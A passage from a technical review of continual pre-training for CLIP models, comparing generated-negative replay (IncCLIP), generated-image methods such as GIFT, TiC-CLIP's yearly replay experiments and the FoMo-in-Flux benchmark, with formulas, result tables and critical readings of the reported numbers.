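4. Adjust the blend by gradient descent, for a fixed number of steps, to bring these similarities between a minimum, $s_{\min}$, and a maximum, $s_{\max}$.
5. Add the result to the image-to-text loss as one more wrong caption for every image in the training batch.

Yan and colleagues generate the negative texts as embeddings because gradient descent can make small changes to a vector but not to a word. The resulting embeddings usually don't correspond to any actual sequence of words. IncCLIP leaves the generated texts out of the text-to-image loss because they have no matching images.

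For generated text $k$ and $B$ sampled images, step 4 minimises

$$L_G=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\max(0,\,s_{\min}-s_{ik})+\max(0,\,s_{ik}-s_{\max})\right],$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and the text. As an invented example, let the limits be 0.2 and 0.4, and let a text have similarities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to three images. The first is 0.1 too low, the second is within the limits and the third is 0.2 too high, so the loss is $(0.1+0+0.2)/3=0.1$. Gradient descent tries to raise the first similarity and lower the third.

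The lower limit excludes obviously wrong captions because the model learns very little from them. In the invented batch used earlier to explain CLIP's loss, the lighthouse photo had a similarity of 0.5 to its own caption and a loss of 0.14. Adding a generated text with a similarity of 0 would raise the loss only to 0.15. A text with a similarity of 0.4 would raise it to 0.42 and train the model much more strongly to separate that text from the photo. A text with a similarity of 0.5 would score the same as the real caption, and if it were effectively a paraphrase, the model would learn to reject a correct description.

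### Real pairs, distillation and weight clipping

In the main experiments, the memory holds 10% as many pairs as the whole dataset. Yan and colleagues fill it by reservoir sampling, which gives every pair seen so far an equal chance of being in the memory.

IncCLIP also distils the last checkpoint's image-text similarities. The image-to-text half of this distillation loss includes the generated texts, so the new model also has to preserve some of the old model's similarities between images and those texts.

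The third addition is weight-norm clipping. Yan and colleagues noticed that the weights often grew larger from chunk to chunk, which made the model generalise less well. After every update, they therefore limit the size of each layer's weights, $W_l$, to a fixed multiple $\gamma$ of their initial size:

$$W_l\leftarrow W_l\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{\gamma\,\|W_l^{\text{init}}\|}{\|W_l\|}\right).$$

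If a layer had just two weights, 6 and 8, their norm would be 10. A limit of 5 would shrink them to 3 and 4, which keeps their ratio. Unlike EWC, this rule doesn't pull weights back towards their old values or estimate which ones matter for old data.

### Results on Conceptual 12M

Yan and colleagues built their streams from Conceptual 12M (CC12M), the web collection that Ni and colleagues also used. To make a class-split stream, they used an ImageNet classifier to label the images in about two million pairs, then divided the 1,000 labels among four chunks, 250 to each. They also tested a version with eight chunks, and a separate stream of two million pairs divided at random into four.

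The table shows results on the class-split streams. All the sequential methods had the same amount of memory. Accuracy is the average zero-shot score on eight image classification datasets, and R@1 measures caption retrieval on Flickr30K. UCIR, Co²L and GeoDL are continual-learning methods that add different forms of distillation to replay.

| Method | Accuracy, 4 chunks | Accuracy, 8 chunks | R@1, 4 chunks | R@1, 8 chunks |
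|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 16.29 | 11.02 | 17.5 | 9.7 |
| UCIR | 16.55 | 11.17 | 18.3 | 10.1 |
| Co²L | 16.84 | 12.62 | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| GeoDL | 17.00 | 12.64 | 18.1 | 12.5 |
| IncCLIP | 21.57 | 17.24 | 24.1 | 16.0 |
| Joint training | 32.61 | – | 35.7 | – |

With four chunks, IncCLIP closed 29% of the gap in accuracy between the best other method and joint training. When the number of chunks rose from four to eight, accuracy fell 4.3 points for IncCLIP and 4.4 for GeoDL, so IncCLIP kept its lead but handled the longer stream no better. On COCO, IncCLIP's R@1 for finding captions was 12.4 with four chunks and 9.5 with eight, compared with 10.1 and 7.0 for the best other method and 18.8 for joint training.

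IncCLIP's advantage was smaller when the chunks had the same distribution. Its ImageNet lead over the other methods was 4.1 points on the four-chunk class split and 2.1 points on the random split.

Backward transfer was −18.48 for IncCLIP and between −28.68 and −31.93 for the others. Like Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's version, it is the average change in accuracy since the model learned each chunk. However, Yan and colleagues include the chunk the model has just learned, where the change is always zero, so their average understates the loss on old data. In a four-chunk stream, losing 29 points on every old chunk would give a score of about −18.5. The test also uses the training pairs themselves, so some of the loss may come from forgetting memorised pairs rather than from losing general ability.

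### More real memory helped more than generated texts

Yan and colleagues added the three parts of the method one at a time. Here are the results with four class-split chunks, starting from replay alone:

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Flickr30K caption R@1 | COCO caption R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 14.45 | 17.5 | 9.6 |
| Adding weight-norm clipping | 16.01 | 21.3 | 10.9 |
| Adding distillation | 17.67 | 22.8 | 11.6 |
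| Adding generated negatives | 18.85 | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The generated negatives, which give the work its name, contributed the least of the three on ImageNet. Clipping, which Yan and colleagues call a trick, accounted for more than half of the gain in finding Flickr30K captions. The negatives helped more with finding Flickr30K images, raising R@1 from 15.1 to 17.1.

The ablation also doesn't show why the negatives helped. They may have passed on information from the old model, or the new model may have benefited just from having more wrong captions. Adding the same number of real captions from memory, or of blends not optimized by gradient descent, would help distinguish these explanations.

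Changing the number of real pairs in memory had a much larger effect:

| Memory, as a share of the dataset | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy | Flickr30K caption R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.82 | 16.90 | 18.2 |
| 5% | 16.68 | 20.16 | 21.6 |
| 10% | 18.95 | 21.82 | 24.1 |
| 20% | 23.61 | 24.92 | 27.2 |
| 50% | 28.29 | 30.61 | 31.6 |

Doubling the memory from 10% to 20% raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.7 points, about four times the gain from generated negatives. For a developer who is allowed to keep old data, storing another 200,000 pairs would be simpler and would avoid the extra text-encoder passes that IncCLIP needs to generate texts for every batch. Yan and colleagues list the efficiency of this generation step as something to improve.

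However, larger memories may also have helped by increasing the number of training updates. If each pass covered both the memory and the new chunk, doubling the memory meant up to 29% more updates per chunk.

The memories were also larger than these percentages suggest. A 10% memory holds about 200,000 pairs, which is 40% of the pairs the model has seen when the second of four chunks begins. A 50% memory can hold every old pair until the fourth chunk, so training with it is close to joint training.

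The complete method does make good use of a small memory. With 1% of the data stored, IncCLIP's average accuracy was 16.90, almost the same as GeoDL's with 10%. *Memory-Efficient Continual Learning with CLIP Models* (King, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2026) also reports that CLIP's contrastive loss works poorly with a small memory. Its method keeps the real examples and adjusts each class's weight in the loss during training. It is designed for fine-tuning on classes or domains that arrive in turn, so it isn't a direct alternative to IncCLIP.

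### GIFT: generated images as positives

Later work on generated replay for CLIP mostly generates images and fine-tunes the model on labelled tasks. In *Synthetic Data is an Elegant GIFT for Continual Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on 11 datasets in sequence, including aircraft, flowers, food and satellite images. Before each task, their method, GIFT, uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 1,000 images from prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name. The class names come from ImageNet, which stands in for CLIP's original training data, and from the tasks already learned. GIFT discards the images after the task, so it has to store only the names.

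GIFT distils the last checkpoint's similarities between these pictures and their prompts. It also uses each picture and its prompt as a positive pair in a contrastive loss, which Yan and colleagues avoided. Wu and colleagues intended the contrastive loss to correct the old model's mistakes. GIFT also limits weight changes with a penalty like EWC's, but during training it keeps updating its estimate of which weights matter.

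The table gives average accuracy in percent for one order of the 11 tasks. The first column covers tasks the model has not yet trained on, so it measures how much of the model's original zero-shot ability remains. ZSCL is an earlier method that distils on real ImageNet pictures.

| Method | Tasks not yet learned | All tasks, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.6 | 77.3 |
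| VR-LwF | 57.2 | 76.6 |
| ZSCL, 100,000 real images | 68.1 | 83.6 |
| GIFT, 1,000 generated images | 69.3 | 86.0 |

GIFT almost completely preserved zero-shot accuracy. Its final model's average accuracy was also within about three points of the 89.2% reached by fine-tuning a separate copy of CLIP for each dataset, where no forgetting between tasks can occur.

Wu and colleagues' tests support some caution about generated positives. Without the adaptive weight penalty, final accuracy was 84.7% with distillation alone and 78.6% with the positive pairs alone. Adding the positive pairs to distillation at a quarter of its weight raised accuracy slightly, to 85.0%, but adding them at equal weight lowered it to 82.4%. A positive pair treats even a flawed picture as a perfect match for its prompt, whereas the old model's probabilities can represent a partial match.

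GIFT beat ZSCL in the table with a hundredth as many images, but this doesn't show that generated images are better than real ones. When Wu and colleagues ran GIFT with 1,000 real ImageNet images, again without the adaptive penalty, it also beat ZSCL, with a final accuracy of 84.0%. With generated images of ImageNet classes alone, it scored 83.7%. It reached 85.0% only when the generated images also covered earlier tasks. Generation helped because it could supply examples of old tasks whose real images were unavailable.

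The generator has to be able to produce images like those in the old tasks. Stable Diffusion generated poor digits and many poor textures and satellite images, but these failures are hard to see in the zero-shot scores. Before CLIP trained on the digits, its accuracy on them averaged 69.9% with GIFT, higher than the original model's 59.4%. Accuracy on satellite images fell from 54.9% to 49.4% with GIFT, but it was only slightly higher, at 50.4%, with ZSCL, which uses real images.

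In *LoRA-Loop*, Wang, Kim and Betke (2025) tried to make the generated images more like those in the real tasks. After CLIP learns a task, they train a small LoRA adapter for Stable Diffusion on two real images per class, one that CLIP matches confidently with the class name and one that it doesn't. The adapted generator later produces eight candidate images for each class, and the method keeps the one that CLIP matches best.

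In their experiments, this raised final accuracy from GIFT's 85.4% to 86.0%. Wu and colleagues had already reported 86.0% for GIFT on the same sequence, so the gain is no larger than the difference between two runs of the baseline. In a second task order, the gain was 0.3 points.

GIFT and LoRA-Loop could in principle be adapted to continual pre-training by using old captions as prompts. Their experiments don't test this, and a thousand pictures might cover a web-scale stream much less well than they cover 11 datasets with 1,201 classes.

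### Generating examples from CLIP itself

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning*, use model inversion as IncCLIP does, but they generate images of old classes and train on them as positives. They explain that many different image vectors can lead a model to the same label, so an inverted image of a "cat" may get the right label while representing something unlike any real cat. Training on that image changes how the model represents cats, and the next round of inversion then starts from a worse model.

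To correct this, they store the mean and spread of each class's real image vectors and generate images whose vectors follow the same distribution. They also reconstruct the input one layer at a time before adjusting it through the whole network, which cuts the number of full-network steps from 3,400 to 600.

With CIFAR-100 divided into ten tasks, ordinary inversion raised the final accuracy of an existing fine-tuning method only from 79.40% to 79.57%. Choosing target vectors that better covered the real distribution raised it to 80.53%, and starting layer by layer raised it to 81.06%. These results are consistent with Yan and colleagues' concern that generated examples are less useful as positives because they differ from real ones. On images of 200 bird species, the full method raised accuracy from 61.1% to 67.3%, but two methods that stored real images reached about 80%.

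Language models can produce replay examples more directly by sampling text from themselves. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that this eliminated forgetting in a toy experiment.

Another option is to use generated examples only for distillation, so that they don't have to be good examples of any class. *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation* takes images from the new task that somewhat resemble an old class and changes their pixel values, by at most 4 on a scale of 255, until the old model places them nearer that class. The new model is then trained to reproduce the old model's probabilities for these images.

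The method concentrates on images near the boundary between old and new classes because their labels change most easily. If the old model gives an image a probability $P$ of belonging to an old class rather than a new one, a small change $\Delta m$ in the difference between the two similarities changes that probability by about

$$\Delta P\approx\frac{1}{\tau}\,P(1-P)\,\Delta m.$$

The factor $P(1-P)$ is 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $P$ is 0.99, so the same change has about 25 times the effect when $P$ is 0.5. IncCLIP's limits on similarity likewise favour texts that the model could easily confuse with the right one. In another case of task fine-tuning, on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, IncCLIP's final accuracy was 83.2% using image-text similarities alone, against 81.1% for the best competing method.

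Generating image vectors is much easier than generating images. *CLIP with Generative Latent Replay* (Frascaroli, Panariello and colleagues, 2024) freezes both of CLIP's encoders and trains a small generator of image vectors for each class. It uses about 15,000 generated vectors per class to adjust the prompts that represent the classes. Across five datasets, including car models, satellite images and skin diseases, final accuracy averaged 86.2%, compared with 55.5% for the original CLIP and 75.5% for the best competing method.

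Here the generated examples work well as positives, partly because the image encoder never changes. A vector that represented a skin disease in the first task still represents it in the last. Continual pre-training would change the encoder and make the stored generators out of date, so this approach wouldn't work unchanged on a stream like IncCLIP's.

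## Nine years of image-text data: TiC-CLIP

IncCLIP gained more from a larger memory of real pairs than from generated texts, but its whole stream had only about two million pairs. Garg and colleagues tested what happens when a developer keeps all the old data, using a stream of 12.7 billion pairs collected between 2014 and 2022. They gave most of the methods the same compute budget so that a method couldn't win just by training longer.

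### Dating the pairs

The pairs come from CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion undated web images with their captions. Its creators took them from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has published snapshots of the web about once a month since 2014. Garg and colleagues dated each pair by the month of the earliest snapshot that contained it. They lost about 0.1 billion pairs that were no longer online.

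The first crawl can happen years after the upload, so a photo posted in 2009 gets a date of 2014 at the earliest. Garg and colleagues compared the crawl dates of 10,000 images with their true upload times from Flickr. The two were clearly correlated, and the researchers consider the crawl date a reasonable substitute on average.

TiC-CLIP groups the data by year and merges 2014 to 2016, which had relatively few pairs, so this stream (TiC-DataComp) has seven chunks. It comes in three sizes, with about 100 million, 1 billion and 12 billion pairs before filtering. The paper also builds two smaller streams, each with four chunks, from collections that already had dates. TiC-YFCC has 15 million Flickr photos up to 2014, and TiC-RedCaps has 12 million Reddit images from 2011 to 2020.

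### A test for every year

In the retrieval test, the model must match images with captions from the same year. Garg and colleagues drew 4,000 pairs at random for each year of TiC-DataComp and repeated the draw three times.

For its classification test, TiC-CLIP selects captions that name exactly one ImageNet category, then uses a separate sentence model to check that each caption is close in meaning to the category's definition. This excludes some captions that use the word in another sense. TiC-CLIP doesn't use CLIP to check the pictures, because that would favour pictures that existing CLIP models already handle well. It removes the test pairs for both tasks from the training data.

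On this retrieval test, OpenAI's CLIP trailed newer models by about 8% on data from 2021–2022. Older tests did not show this gap. On ImageNet variants with sketches or unusual photographs, OpenAI's models even looked slightly more robust than the newer ones.

Besides being newer, the later models differ from OpenAI's in that they were trained on data from Common Crawl. The test pairs also came from Common Crawl, so these models might have had an advantage on this kind of data or even seen some of the pairs. This is less likely to explain the drop because the comparison accounts for how well each model retrieves pairs from 2014–2016, and the pattern remained when Garg and colleagues retrained models without the test pairs.

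The decline varied by subject. Pictures from Flickr showed little change. On motor vehicles, OpenAI's models fell behind by 4% according to the main text and 7% according to an appendix. Images in the "mask" category shifted from masquerade masks to surgical ones.

### The competing methods

Let $C$ be the standard compute budget for one yearly round and $D$ the amount of data in one chunk. The comparison includes sequential training, which uses $C$ per round, and Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which uses about $1.2C$. It also includes joint training from scratch, which Garg and colleagues call the Oracle and which uses $tC$ in year $t$. Two other methods replay old data. Full replay starts from the last checkpoint and mixes the new chunk with all the old ones, and partial replay does the same but limits the old data to $D$. The last two methods are restart, which uses all the data so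 far but begins from random weights with a budget of only $C$, and patching, which trains on the new chunk and then averages the resulting weights with older ones.

Over seven years, the Oracle's costs add up to $28C$, against $7C$ for a method that spends $C$ each year. These are the results at the largest scale, with accuracy and retrieval scores in percent:

| Method | Total compute | ImageNet | Average of 28 fixed tests | Backward transfer | In-period retrieval |
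|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | $7C$ | 66.5 | 61.0 | 63.1 | 68.9 |
| Full replay | $7C$ | 71.6 | 64.8 | 70.7 | 68.5 |
| Full replay, extra compute | $9C$ | 72.8 | 66.7 | 71.0 | 68.6 |
| Oracle | $28C$ | 73.3 | 65.8 | – | – |

The fixed-test scores are the last model's zero-shot accuracy, and the retrieval scores are averages over the models from all seven years. Sequential training matched full replay on the year each model had just been trained on but scored 7.6 points lower on earlier years. It also scored 5.1 points lower on ImageNet, so replay improved general ability as well as memory of old web pages.

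Garg and colleagues didn't report retrieval scores for the Oracle at this scale. At the next scale down, full replay came within 2.2 points of the Oracle on earlier years and 1.3 points on the current year.

### Why the savings are 2.5, 2.7 and 4 times

Dividing the Oracle's total cost by that of a method with a fixed yearly budget gives

$$\frac{T(T+1)C/2}{TC}=\frac{T+1}{2}.$$

This factor is 4 for the seven chunks of TiC-DataComp and 2.5 for the four chunks of TiC-YFCC and TiC-RedCaps. The abstract gives 2.5, but the introduction gives 2.7. The higher figure comes from the one-billion-pair version of TiC-DataComp, where full replay needed about 50% more compute to come close to the Oracle on fixed tests.

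The ratio follows from the number of updates. The experimental finding is that the method that used less compute was only slightly less accurate.

As in Hu and colleagues' experiments, replay saves no compute for a developer who needs only the final model. The Oracle's seventh model alone took $7C$ of compute, the same as the entire series of replay updates, and was 1.7 points more accurate on ImageNet. When replay was given extra compute, its last model had received about 30% more total training than the last Oracle. It was still half a point behind on ImageNet, but its average across the 28 tests was higher.

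Replay also distributes training unevenly across the years. If all chunks are the same size, the first one receives all of round one, half of round two, a third of round three and so on:

$$C\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac17\right)\approx 2.59C.$$

By the end, full replay has used only $C/7$ of compute, or about $0.14C$, on the newest chunk, while the last Oracle uses $C$ on each chunk. Full replay therefore favours old data, which may explain why it did so well on backward transfer but slightly worse than sequential training on the current year.

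The problem gets worse as the number of chunks grows. Li and colleagues, whose language stream has more than a hundred monthly chunks, got better results by reserving half of each round for new data.

### Starting from the old checkpoint did little harm

Earlier work on warm-starting suggested that a network trained first on part of the data can end up worse than one trained from scratch. Garg and colleagues saw little sign of this with CLIP. On TiC-RedCaps, full replay reached 32.2% on ImageNet, close to the Oracle's 32.7%. Restart, which used the same data and yearly budget but began from random weights, reached only 11.7% because it lacked the several rounds of training already in full replay's checkpoint.

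They also tested ordinary supervised training on ImageNet, adding the data in two, four or eight random parts and replaying all the earlier parts each time, with the total number of training steps unchanged. Accuracy was 80.9% with all the data available from the start, 80.8% with two parts, 80.6% with four and 80.0% with eight. Hu and colleagues' supervised encoders lost almost five points over four random chunks, but those encoders were trained without replay and tested on other datasets.

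### Distillation and patching

Distillation had preserved much of CLIP's knowledge in smaller experiments such as Mod-X. Garg and colleagues compared it with replay on the three smallest streams, where LwF, the distillation method, received 20–27% more compute than sequential training and ordinary full replay.

| Stream | Measure | Sequential | LwF | Full replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiC-DataComp, medium | ImageNet | 19.2 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
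| TiC-DataComp, medium | Backward transfer | 25.7 | 25.6 | 33.8 |
| TiC-RedCaps | ImageNet | 19.3 | 21.6 | 32.2 |
| TiC-RedCaps | Backward transfer | 33.0 | 35.4 | 48.9 |
| TiC-YFCC | ImageNet | 17.3 | 16.9 | 29.3 |
| TiC-YFCC | Backward transfer | 42.2 | 36.6 | 66.4 |

TiC-CLIP reports in its text that LwF improves backward transfer by 7% on the medium TiC-DataComp stream, but its table shows no improvement there. LwF's relative gain on TiC-RedCaps is 7%, from 33.0 to 35.4, so the text may name the wrong stream. On TiC-YFCC, LwF's distillation worsened retrieval from old years and improved retrieval from the current year from 48.4 to 56.0, the opposite of what one would expect from a method that protects old knowledge.

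Full replay beat LwF by a wide margin on every measure in the table while using less compute. When Garg and colleagues gave full replay about as much compute as LwF on the medium stream, its ImageNet accuracy rose to 30.0%. For a developer who has the old data, LwF's extra forward pass through the old model was a poor use of compute.

The test tells us less about how well distillation works for a developer who has no old data. TiC-CLIP used the basic form of distillation, which also passes on the old model's wrong matches, and didn't run it at the two larger scales. On the medium stream, the old models were weak and had little worth preserving. Mod-X had also helped less on a stream that started from a weak model.

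TiC-CLIP also tested elastic weight consolidation on the medium stream, with four penalty strengths. All four gave lower ImageNet accuracy and backward transfer than plain sequential training. The strongest penalty performed worst, lowering ImageNet accuracy from 19.2% to 17.0%.

Patching needs no old training data and adds almost no compute. If $\theta_t$ are the weights after training on chunk $t$, the patched weights are

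$$\bar\theta_t=(1-\alpha)\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+\alpha\,\theta_t,$$

and the next round starts from $\bar\theta_t$. A weight of 2 in the old patched model and 4 in the new one becomes 3 if $\alpha$ is 0.5. Garg and colleagues chose the mix that gave the best retrieval on earlier years, so they did need to keep some old test data. The table compares patching with replay on the one-billion-pair stream:

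| Method | ImageNet | Backward transfer | In-period retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 44.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| Patching | 45.8 | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| Partial replay, favouring recent years | 47.3 | 60.4 | 58.4 |
| Partial replay, equal years | 47.7 | 60.9 | 58.2 |
| Full replay | 48.9 | 62.1 | 57.3 |
| Full replay, extra compute | 53.0 | 63.0 | 57.8 |
| Oracle | 53.6 | 64.3 | 58.6 |

Patching achieved about a quarter of the gain from full replay, both on ImageNet and on earlier years. Later experiments were more favourable to weight averaging. *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, a 2024 study of merging CLIP checkpoints, also allowed training to draw on two million pairs of the kind used in the original pre-training. Masip and colleagues conclude from that study that a running average of the weights gave the best balance between keeping old knowledge and learning new material.

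### Keeping only part of the past

Both versions of partial replay in the table keep one chunk's worth of old data. One divides it equally among all past years. The other halves the data it already holds at each step, so by the seventh round half of the memory comes from the previous year, a quarter from the year before that, and only 1/32 from each of the two oldest chunks.

Partial replay with equal amounts of data from each earlier year achieved 87% of full replay's improvement in backward transfer and 71% of its improvement on ImageNet. Garg and colleagues say this reduces the buffer by a factor of 3.5, from $7D$ to $2D$, counting the new chunk. The old data alone shrinks from $6D$ to $D$.

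Partial replay lowered accuracy more on the smaller streams. ImageNet accuracy was 23.9% with equal partial replay and 29.3% with full replay on TiC-YFCC, and 27.8% and 32.2% on TiC-RedCaps. Those streams also had more training steps relative to the amount of data, so a small memory meant repeating the same pairs more often.

Choosing the old pairs more carefully didn't help. On TiC-YFCC, Garg and colleagues kept the pairs that the previous model matched best, then tried the ones it matched worst. ImageNet accuracy differed by less than 0.2% from random selection. On the medium stream, accuracy fell from 22.1% to 18.1% when they favored pairs the model had seen least and repeated old pairs to balance the years.

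### Restarting the learning rate

CLIP training normally raises the learning rate from zero to its maximum during a warm-up, then lowers it along a cosine curve. Garg and colleagues repeated the cosine curve in every yearly round. Loss jumped each time the rate went back up, then fell faster than it does in training from scratch.

Warm-up was useful only in the first round. Without it, ImageNet accuracy after the first chunk of the one-billion-pair stream was 24.1% instead of 29.9%. In later rounds, leaving it out raised final ImageNet accuracy from 47.6% to 48.9% and in-period retrieval from 53.0 to 57.3. In a conference presentation, Garg and colleagues note that a difference like this often corresponds to two or three times the compute. The largest runs, however, needed a short warm-up, a tenth of the original length, to keep training stable.

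The maximum learning rate mattered even more. The medium stream used 0.00025 in the first round, and keeping that value in later rounds gave 24.0% on ImageNet. Lowering it to 0.0001 gave 19.0%, doubling it to 0.0005 gave 10.1%, and raising it to 0.001 caused training to break down.

This doesn't seem to be a general rule for continual pre-training. Li and colleagues found that a language model updated every month did best with a maximum learning rate 30 times lower than in its first round. Garg and colleagues used full replay and only seven rounds. Each round made up a seventh of the training, so a very low learning rate would have wasted much of the training budget.

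TiC-CLIP also tested holding the learning rate constant and lowering it only in the last fifth of training, when a finished model was needed. The next round could then continue from the checkpoint before the decay, which avoided the jump in loss. With full replay on the medium stream, ImageNet accuracy rose from 24.0% to 28.2%, using about 20% more compute. The Oracle also improved, from 25.5% to 28.9%, so the jumps in loss were apparently not the main obstacle to matching it.

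### A filter that favours older pictures

Developers usually filter web data before training because many of its captions are poor. Garg and colleagues compared two filters. The basic one keeps English captions of reasonable length and images that aren't too small. The stricter one, Bestpool, also uses an existing CLIP model to check that each image matches its caption, and selects images that resemble those in ImageNet.

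With full replay at the largest scale, Bestpool raised ImageNet accuracy from 63.5% to 71.6% and the average over the fixed tests from 58.7% to 64.8%. But it kept a larger share of the pairs from 2014–2015 than from 2021–2022, a bias the basic filter did not have. An older CLIP model may well give a low score to a good caption about something that became common after its training ended, and ImageNet contains older photographs.

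Garg and colleagues conclude that Bestpool hurts retrieval on dated pairs by more than 5%, based on a chart comparing Oracle models trained with each filter. The chart also shows the Bestpool model doing worse on 2022 data than on 2016 data. However, in their table of continually trained models, in-period retrieval with full replay was 68.5 with Bestpool and 55.5 with the basic filter, and backward and forward transfer were also higher with Bestpool. Garg and colleagues don't reconcile the two results, so the bias towards older data is better established than its effect on retrieval.

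Other research supports the broader concern that a filter can improve results on standard tests while worsening something they don't measure. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, a 2025 study, compared CLIP-filtered data with unfiltered English data in five settings. In all five, filtering lowered the average error on tests centred on Western content and raised it on tests of cultural diversity. In one setting, the error fell from 23.2% to 22.1% on the Western-centred tests and rose from 49.5% to 55.0% on the cultural diversity tests.

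### Replay needs lasting access to old data

Garg and colleagues recommend full replay partly because storage costs far less than compute at this scale. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) likewise argues that continual learning researchers in general should try to save GPU time instead of memory, and reports that even simple replay does well with plenty of stored examples. But full replay isn't possible when a developer has lost access to the old data or has to delete it.

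The benchmark itself has this problem. Apple's public *TiC-DataComp* release contains lists of identifiers for each month and year but not the images, which users have to download from their original websites. In April 2025, Hong, Hutson and colleagues tried to download a random 12.8 million CommonPool pairs for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). All the links had worked in early 2023, but 21.4% now failed. About a third of these failures were dead links, and in 19% of them the website refused access.

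A researcher who repeats the TiC-CLIP experiments today therefore trains on a smaller stream than Garg and colleagues did. The missing images may not distort the timeline much, because those that Hong and colleagues could date had about the same spread of ages as the surviving ones. The effect on accuracy can also be small. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) could download 119 million of the 128 million pairs in CommonPool's medium version, and its reproductions of earlier results differed from the originals by up to about one percentage point. To avoid training on the whole stream, researchers can start from the checkpoints Apple released and train on the next month or year.

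A developer who saved the images can keep replaying them after the links die, but may not be allowed to. Hong and colleagues found passports, credit cards and children's health information in their sample. They estimate that CommonPool as a whole includes at least 136,000 résumés of identifiable people and 100 million pictures of faces that its blurring tool missed. They argue that privacy laws can apply to such data even though it was once public. LAION-5B, a similar collection, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and returned in August 2024 without the links to that material.

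Deleting pairs from the replay memory stops future training on them, but the last checkpoint has already been trained on them, and every later update starts from that checkpoint. Retraining the Oracle from scratch on the remaining data would produce a model never trained on the deleted pairs. Its ImageNet score and compute use don't measure this advantage.

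## Small, frequent updates to CLIP: the FoMo-in-Flux study

Garg and colleagues updated CLIP once a year with huge amounts of new data. Between such updates, users may find that a deployed model can't recognise certain fungi, traffic signs or medical images, but these gaps rarely justify retraining the whole model. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining*, Roth, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) studied how to fill them through a long series of small updates, which they compare to minor software versions.

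The FoMo-in-Flux benchmark combines 63 datasets with about 2.5 million images and 23,045 concepts. The model trains on 41 of the datasets, which range from birds and paintings to satellite images and tissue samples. The other 22, including ImageNet, serve only as tests.

Most of the datasets had class labels but no captions, so Roth and colleagues used one model to describe each image and another to combine the description with the class name. For example, the caption for one bird photo described a small green bird known as the Acadian Flycatcher. For simple synthetic shapes, a program wrote captions from the known positions, sizes and colours. Roth and colleagues also generated pictures of obscure animals and objects to represent rare concepts.

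In the main experiments, a CLIP model goes through 20 updates, each with concepts that appear in no other update. The model has 150 million parameters and was already pre-trained on about two billion image-text pairs from the web. By default, about a third of the training pairs in each update come from the new concepts, a third from earlier updates and a third from a web collection like the one used in pre-training.

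The benchmark gives two scores. Knowledge accumulation is the average accuracy across all concepts in the 41 training datasets, including those that haven't arrived yet. Zero-shot retention is the average score on the 22 held-out datasets. New learning can also raise the retention score, since both groups of datasets include traffic signs, sketches and satellite images. A model could forget some of its pre-training and still improve on those tests.

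### A budget that counts memory

Roth and colleagues allow unlimited storage of old data but give every method the same compute budget for each update. They charge for memory as well as arithmetic. If one training step takes $F$ operations and a peak of $M$ gigabytes of GPU memory, its cost is

$$F\times\frac{M}{M_{\text{full}}},$$

where $M_{\text{full}}$ is the memory that full fine-tuning needs. LoRA uses 14% fewer operations and 13% less memory. A step therefore costs about $0.86\times0.87=0.75$ times as much, so LoRA gets 1,898 steps per update where full fine-tuning gets 1,420.

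The study plots most of the final scores without listing them, so this table gives the methods' relative positions.

| Method | What it trains | Steps per update | New knowledge | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 1,420 | Highest | Lowest |
| GaLore | All weights, using simplified gradients | – | High | Low |
| LoRA | Small added matrices | 1,898 | Moderate | Moderate |
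| VeRA | Vectors that scale fixed random matrices | 1,898 | Very low | High |
| BitFit, LNFit | Only bias terms or normalisation layers | 3,179 | Very low | High |
| Synaptic Intelligence | All weights, with a penalty on change | 1,418 | Like full fine-tuning | Like full fine-tuning |
| EWC | All weights, with a penalty on change | 14 | Very low | High |
| Moving-average merging | All weights, then averages old and new | 1,420 | High | Slightly above the original model |

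Full fine-tuning raised knowledge accumulation by about 9.0 points and lowered retention by about 3.2. Apart from merging, the methods that forgot less generally also learned less.

EWC's result is weak evidence about the penalty itself, because the model hardly trained. Roth and colleagues count EWC as using 99 times as many operations per step as fine-tuning, which leaves only 14 steps per update. Yet they describe the method as estimating which weights matter once after each update. If the extra operations were counted only once per update, EWC would have had about 1,300 steps.

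Freezing the image encoder allowed more steps within the budget (12,982 per update), but training both encoders still gave a better balance of learning and retention.

Larger models generally forgot less under full fine-tuning:

| Parameters | Change in knowledge accumulation | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | +9.0 | −3.2 |
| 428 million | +9.4 | +0.8 |
| 986 million | +10.1 | −1.5 |
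| 1.37 billion | +9.8 | −0.05 |

This experiment kept the number of steps fixed, so the larger models used more compute. It therefore doesn't test the claim in Roth and colleagues' summary that size helps even within the same compute budget. Size also doesn't guarantee retention. In *CLIP-FMoE* (2026), plain fine-tuning of a CLIP model similar to the 428-million-parameter one lowered average zero-shot accuracy by nearly 4%.

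### Merging old and new weights

Moving-average merging starts each update from the merged model $\theta_{t-1}$, fine-tunes it to get $\theta'_t$, and then averages the two:

$$\theta_t=w\,\theta_{t-1}+(1-w)\,\theta'_t.$$

Patching in TiC-CLIP uses the same kind of average but trains without old data. Here, merging is an addition to replay.

If $\Delta_t=\theta'_t-\theta_{t-1}$ is the change made by fine-tuning and $w=0.9$, the model after 20 updates is

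$$\theta_{20}=\theta_0+0.1\,(\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\dots+\Delta_{20}).$$

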